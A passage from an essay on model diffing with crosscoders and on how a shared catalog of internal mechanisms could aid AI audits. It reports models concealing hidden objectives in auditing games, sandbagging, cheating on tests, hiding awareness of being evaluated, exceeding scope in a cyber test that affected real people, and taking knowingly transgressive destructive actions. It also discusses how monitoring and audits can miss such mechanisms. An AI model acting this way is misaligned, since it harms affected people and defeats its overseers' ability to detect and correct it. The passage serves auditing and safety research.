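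The second is duplication, which Minder and colleagues call latent decoupling. A crosscoder can represent a shared concept with one feature for both models, or with two features that are always active together, one for each model. The penalty is f‖d_base‖ + f‖d_chat‖ either way, so training doesn't favor the single shared feature. They found pairs of supposedly unique features, one from each model, whose directions were identical.

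To detect both faults, they asked how well a chat-only feature could help explain the base model's activations. They found the multiple β of the feature that best fitted each model's activations and took the ratio

ν = β_base / β_chat

A value near 0 means the feature really is specific to the chat model, and a value near 1 means it is equally present in both models. They calculated one ratio for the part of the activations the crosscoder reconstructed, to detect duplication, and another for the part it missed, to detect shrinkage.

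On Gemma 2 2B, the standard crosscoder had 3,176 features labelled as chat-only, and most of them failed this test. The remedy was to replace the penalty with BatchTopK, a rule that keeps only the strongest features in each batch of inputs, here an average of 100 per input. BatchTopK doesn't penalize long directions, so training no longer pushes the weaker one to zero. Duplicate features take up two of the limited places, so training favors a single shared feature instead. Most chat-only features in the new crosscoder passed the test.

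The chat-only features found with BatchTopK also mattered more for behaviour. Minder and colleagues added chat-only features to the base model's activations, ran the rest of the chat model on the result, and measured how far its predictions were from those of the unmodified chat model. With BatchTopK, the half of the features that looked most specific to the chat model closed 50% of the gap near the start of a response, compared with 6% for the other half. In the standard crosscoder, features that looked more specific to the chat model did no better than the rest.

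Even with this remedy, a crosscoder cannot distinguish a concept that is new to the chat model from an old one that now responds to different inputs. Comparing lengths can also make features look shared when they are not. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared two models with different architectures and counted 18,940 features as shared because they had similar lengths in both, but some of these features pointed in exactly opposite directions in the two models.

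### Between families

Most of these transfers were between models with a common developer, and often a common ancestor. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) trained a crosscoder on two chat models from different families, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. They reserved 5% of its 131,072 features as exclusive to one model and prevented those from contributing to the other.

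To check the shared features, they took a steering vector that makes Llama flatter the user and translated it into Qwen's activations. They found the shared features whose Llama directions were closest to the vector, then averaged the matching Qwen directions, giving more weight to closer matches. Adding the result to Qwen's activations produced very similar flattery. No feature in the crosscoder had a cosine similarity above 0.38 with the original vector, so the translation did not depend on a single flattery feature.

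The exclusive features are especially important for a catalog because a list based on one model family would miss those found only in another. One in Qwen affected how the model discussed subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. By default, the model refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the feature produced propaganda, while suppressing it produced a more truthful answer. When the feature was translated to Llama, it had almost no effect. Llama therefore has no matching direction with the same effect, though it may still have the concept.

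Jiralerspong and Bricken found this feature in all five of their training runs, but found a Llama feature for claims of American superiority in only four. They caution that most features their method labels as exclusive do not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. They also chose the share of exclusive features in advance, so it does not measure how different the models are.

They later found a similar political feature in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B and regard this as a replication in a separate model. But DeepSeek built that model by further training a Qwen3-8B base model, so the replication is less independent than they suggest.

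Learned maps can also connect models from different families. Oozeer and colleagues (2025) used one to connect a single pair of layers. One way to test such a map is to put the translated activation into the second model and measure how much its predictions change.

 

In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) connected all the layers of two models at once. They used seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, which gives 42 ordered pairs, 30 of them between families. Their method learns which layers of the first model to combine for each layer of the second, and the combination can change with the prompt.

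On one retrieval test, the method scored 0.83 out of 1 for models of similar size, compared with 0.73 for a version that always paired layers at the same relative depth. Each layer of the second model drew on a band of neighbouring layers in the first, and allowing only one source layer made every retrieval score worse, so a catalog should probably record a range of depths for a feature rather than a single layer. Sudakov and colleagues also transferred a steering intervention and a hallucination-detection probe more successfully than earlier methods did. Their main averages group model pairs by size, so these averages do not show how much accuracy is lost when a map crosses between model families.

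*Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) found that simple linear maps between independently trained models largely preserved the accuracy of text classifiers. The researchers fitted each map with the classification task in mind, so the result is weaker evidence that a general-purpose map would work for a feature nobody had planned to transfer.

All of these experiments transfer features or directions, but a circuit also includes the connections between them. In one GPT-2 test, for example, Chen and colleagues translated a feature that makes an attention head in the small model rest on the first token, where it has little effect. The feature did the same to a head in the medium model, but there it also did the opposite, switching attention on. A researcher can use a translated feature as a starting point for finding a circuit in a new model, but still has to trace and test the circuit's connections there.

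## How a shared catalog would change model audits

Auditors mostly test a model by giving it tasks and watching what it does. Some now also look at its internal activations, but they usually have to work out what to look for each time.

### Why auditors want internal evidence

A behavioural test is informative only if the model would act the same way outside the test, and this is becoming harder to assume. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models before release, reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), states that many of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening,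 some faster than the researchers expected.

An outside observer cannot easily tell when a model suspects it is being tested, because the model may still behave normally. In one AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organizations. Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether they did so because of better training or because they knew they were being tested. The models would behave well in the test under either explanation, so repeating it would not settle the question, but evidence of what they represented internally might.

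The evaluation group METR raised a broader doubt in October 2026. In a *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) itself lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

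### Auditing games

Researchers can test auditing methods by training a model to have a hidden behaviour and asking auditors to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues did this with a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One bias was a preference for recipes that include chocolate. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so.

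Three of the four teams of auditors found the hidden objective, but it is less clear how much of their success came from looking inside the model. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, say that success on this task in earlier work depended crucially on access to the training data. Trenton Bricken and colleagues had found that AI agents could do the task with a sparse autoencoder trained on the data that included the invented study, but not with one trained on other text. The autoencoder may therefore have worked partly as a way to search for incriminating documents.

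People who have learned what a model is hiding cannot repeat the audit as a fair test. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore used an AI agent as the auditor and 56 models trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Each behaviour appears in four models, which differ in how the researchers taught the behaviour and how they trained the model not to admit it. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per run and succeeded if any of them was right.

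With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. It used a second AI model to write many openings of texts, which the target then continued as plain text instead of as a chat. Tools that read or changed activations helped less, and their effect depended on how the researchers had trained the target:

| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned to hide it | Average change in success with internal tools |
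|---|---|---|
| Documents describing the behaviour | Imitating answers that reveal nothing | +6.7 points |
| Conversations showing the behaviour | Imitating answers that reveal nothing | About +1 point |
| Documents describing the behaviour | Also learning from confessions as bad examples | −3.5 points |
| Conversations showing the behaviour | Also learning from confessions as bad examples | −3.8 points |

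Internal tools made a large difference in some cases. For example, one model criticized proposed AI rules, but only when discussing specific legislation. With chat alone, the agent found this in one of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, it found this in eight, because it saw features related to AI regulation and then asked about policy. Even in this case, two tools that only used prompts succeeded in 15 of 16 runs.

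The agent often failed to use the internal evidence it had, so these results do not show that such evidence is useless. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the listed tests. The autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked only general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that checking a hypothesis is much easier than thinking of the right one. A catalog could help an agent come up with the right hypothesis, because an entry would connect a pattern of activity to a possible behaviour and a way to test for it.

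In other cases, questioning a model is not enough. In December 2025, AISI published an auditing game that tested ten methods for detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, auditors could not identify the sandbagging models from their inputs and outputs alone.

### Internal methods in audits before release

Anthropic has also used methods that examine a model's internals on models it was preparing to release. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a natural language autoencoder, a tool made of two language models. One turns an activation into a written explanation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that explanation. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, so the explanation has to carry information about the activation.

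During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, this tool helped explain why early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Its explanations mentioned the other language long before the model used it, as if the model had inferred that the user was not a native English speaker. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples that paired a translated English prompt with an untranslated answer.

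In another case, Opus 4.6 received an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had already worked out the answer and relied on its own result instead of the tool's. An attribution graph supported this account, showing a stronger path from the earlier answer than from the tool's result.

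Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that its internal activity indicated it was aware these actions were transgressive. The actions alone would not have shown whether the model understood this.

Natural language autoencoders also found signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested when it did not say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined 50 random tokens from each response in 16 evaluations. In ten of the evaluations, more than 5% of responses showed signs of evaluation awareness, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned suspecting a test. The measure rose or fell as expected when the researchers strengthened or weakened the model's internal representation of being tested. But it cannot show how strongly the model believed it was in a test, and the autoencoders'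 written explanations often contain false details.

The researchers then returned to the model from the 2025 auditing game. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could discover that the model was exploiting known reward-model biases without access to its training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. The natural language autoencoder mainly helped the agents connect externally visible odd behaviour, such as adding chocolate to a recipe, with a common cause. It did not significantly increase the number of individual biases they found.

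### What auditors could do with a catalog

The simplest use of a shared catalog is to look for a known mechanism. Anthropic did something similar for Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Section 4b*, a reader's notes on the model's system card. An automated system selected autoencoder features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking, then checked for them in transcripts sampled during training. A companion page, *White-Box Interpretability*, lists features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". These features belong to one model's dictionary, so a catalog would still need a test for finding them in other models.

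Auditors could also compare a new model with its predecessor and, if most mechanisms have stayed the same, concentrate on what has changed. In a 2025 study that Sheshadri and colleagues cite, Minder and colleagues gave an AI agent a model's activations from before and after narrow training. The agent identified the subject of that training much more accurately than agents that could only question the model. Changes between two generations of a commercial model are far broader, so would be harder to interpret.

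An audit that compares an old model with a new one needs to allow for errors in the tests. Suppose a catalog has 200 mechanisms confirmed in the old model, and all of them survive unchanged in the new one. If the tests detect 90% of the mechanisms present, about 20 will seem to have disappeared. Running the same tests again on the old model would show how many apparent losses to expect when nothing has changed.

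Published comparisons already need clearer definitions. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) examines figures from the Mythos 5.2 system card. A judge model linked internal evidence of test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models. cheema objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. A catalog entry could specify a standard intervention to measure the effect, so auditors could compare results across models.

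A third use is to state how much of a model's computation the catalog accounts for. For activations, a common measure is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (mean of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (mean of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h is an activation, ĥ is the version rebuilt from the explanation, and h̄ is the average activation. The natural language autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested had values between 0.6 and 0.8.

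A high average FVE can hide a rare but dangerous mechanism. Suppose a mechanism is active on one token in 10,000, where it accounts for as much variance as an average token has in total. Leaving it out of the catalog would lower the overall FVE by only 0.01 percentage points. Auditors should therefore calculate coverage separately for the situations that worry them, and examine any prompt where it is unusually low. For circuits, they should also measure how much of the behaviour remains when only the listed mechanisms run, because an explanation can reconstruct an activation without describing how the model uses it.

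### How a lookup can mislead

A pattern can match a catalog entry without serving the same function. In yeast, for example, the two regulators in some feed-forward loops were not always active together. Similarly, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for evaluation awareness in 50 ordinary coding conversations and flagged two, but both were about designing evaluations. The model probably represented evaluation as the topic of the conversation rather than as its own situation.

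A false match can also distract an auditor from better evidence. One AuditBench tool changed activations to make models more honest, but the altered models often generated false admissions of misalignment. The auditing agent investigated these admissions, and its success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%.

The opposite error occurs when a model implements a known function in a form the catalog does not list, as with the modular-addition networks that did not place numbers on a circle. In AuditBench, tools that examine a model's internals often failed on a behaviour learned from conversations, even when they had helped with the same behaviour learned from documents. Results can also depend on the layer examined. In the 2025 game, a natural language autoencoder trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint found references to reward-model bias. Others trained on a layer two thirds of the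 way through found individual biases but not the idea that connected them.

Finally, a mechanism may be missing from the catalog. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* warns that people may not be able to interpret future systems' internal representations as they can today's. New designs might also do more of their reasoning in hidden internal states. A catalog based on current models could be a poor guide to such systems. If an auditor finds no matches, the result shows at most that these tests did not find any of the listed mechanisms.

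### What a match is worth

Even a fairly accurate test produces mostly false matches when the mechanism is rare. Suppose one model in 50 has a harmful mechanism. A recognition test finds 90% of the models that have it (its sensitivity) and wrongly matches 10% of those that don't. The auditor follows each match with an ablation or another causal test, which 80% of true matches and 5% of false matches pass. For 1,000 models, the expected numbers are:

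| | Models with the mechanism | Models without it | Share with the mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| Match the recognition test | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| Also pass the causal test | 14.4 | 4.9 | 75% |

A match on the first test is right only about 16% of the time, because the 10% error rate applies to many more models. The causal test raises this to about 75%, which is enough to justify a detailed investigation but is not conclusive.

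The two tests together also miss 5.6 of the 20 affected models, or 28%. A model that fails the causal test may still have the mechanism. Of the 96.7 models that match at first and then fail the causal test, 3.6 have it, or 3.7%, which is nearly twice the rate among all models.

This calculation assumes that a false match is unlikely to pass the causal test. But Wu and colleagues found that interventions on a small network could have the predicted effects even when the explanation was wrong. If 50% of false matches passed the causal test instead of 5%, only 23% of models that passed both tests would have the mechanism.

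Searching for more entries produces more false matches. If a model has none of 100 listed mechanisms, an auditor should expect ten matches on the recognition tests. Assuming the errors are independent, there is a 39% chance that at least one mechanism will pass both its recognition test and its causal test.

The same recognition test is much more reliable for common mechanisms. If nine in ten models have a mechanism, a match is correct about 99% of the time. A catalog will therefore be most reliable for ordinary mechanisms such as induction, which rarely worry an auditor by themselves. Identifying them can still help, because it leaves less of the model to investigate.

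### What auditors gain and lose by sharing

A shared catalog would save auditors work mainly by helping them decide what to test. Auditors who start with a good hypothesis could skip much of the exploratory tracing, which often gives no clear insight. The catalog would save less work on a new model that still needs a dictionary of features, and auditors would need to run follow-up tests on every match for a rare mechanism.

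A shared catalog would make audits easier to compare. If two developers measure evaluation awareness with different prompts, tools and cutoffs, their results may differ because of the methods rather than the models. The catalog could define one procedure for both. But the same procedure can work better on one model than another, so auditors would need to know its error rate for each kind of model.

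Outside auditors often have too little information to check a developer's claims. One METR review relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic had the right to veto the review's publication, although it made no redactions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers. Access has improved in some respects. Journalist Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reports that Anthropic has begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team.

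With a public catalog, a developer could run agreed tests and publish the results without releasing the model's weights. Readers would at least know what the tests measured. The results would count as independent evidence only if outside auditors could choose some of the inputs, see the raw results and confirm that the tested model is the one in use. Developers might keep entries about their best models secret for commercial reasons. The catalog would then mostly describe open models, which may differ from the ones that most need auditing.

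A shared catalog could also make auditors miss the same things. Suppose five auditors each have a 20% chance of missing a harmful mechanism. If their errors are independent, all five will miss it 0.03% of the time (0.2⁵). But if they all rely solely on the same catalog, and it omits 10% of harmful mechanisms, they will all miss at least that 10%, a rate about 300 times higher.

AuditBench offers some evidence that a shared resource can narrow an auditor's search. In one setup, the agent could read summaries of conversations that another tool, Petri, had produced from a standard set of scenarios. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them. They found models that deferred to users who were wrong in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without the summaries. But they found a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60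 for agents using chat alone.

Auditors could reduce this risk by searching the model before they open the catalog, or by having one team work without it. Methods that do not depend on a fixed list, such as natural language autoencoders, would also help. A published test may also become less useful if developers train models to pass it.

### What an entry should record

Before auditors rely on an entry, it should contain enough information for them to repeat the test and judge the result:

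| What to record | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| The steps of the mechanism, its connections and the details that vary | To recognize different forms of the same mechanism |
| The function and the conditions under which it holds | To avoid inferring a function from wiring alone |
| The recognition test, including inputs, range of layers, tools and cutoffs | To repeat the search, since different methods can find different circuits |
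| A causal test with a predicted result | To check that the mechanism affects behaviour in the new model |
| The effect of the same intervention on unrelated tasks | To rule out general damage to the model |
| Sensitivity and false-match rate, with results from untrained or otherwise suitable control models | To calculate how much a match is worth |
| Every model tested, including failures, with its architecture, training data and ancestry | To judge whether the new model is similar and whether the confirmations are independent |
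| An estimate of how common the mechanism is | To set the starting probability before the test |
| Known gaps, the date and who has repeated the work | To see where the entry may be incomplete or out of date |

The error rates may be the hardest part to supply, because researchers need models that they already know contain or lack the mechanism. For each hidden behaviour, AuditBench provides four models that have it and 52 that don't. Suppose a test classified all 56 correctly. Even if each model counted as an independent case, researchers could conclude with 95% confidence only that the test's sensitivity is above 47% and, as a separate estimate, that its false-match rate is below about 5.6%. To establish a sensitivity of at least 90% with the same confidence, they would need to test 29 models with the behaviour and miss none.

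The real uncertainty is greater because all 56 models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Models that share a hidden behaviour may produce it through different mechanisms, so researchers would have to identify the mechanism in each model before using that model to test an entry. Sheshadri and colleagues note that their models may be easier to audit than models in which harmful behaviour develops during ordinary training. Researchers should therefore measure an entry's error rates across several model families and several ways of training the behaviour, and report the results for each separately.
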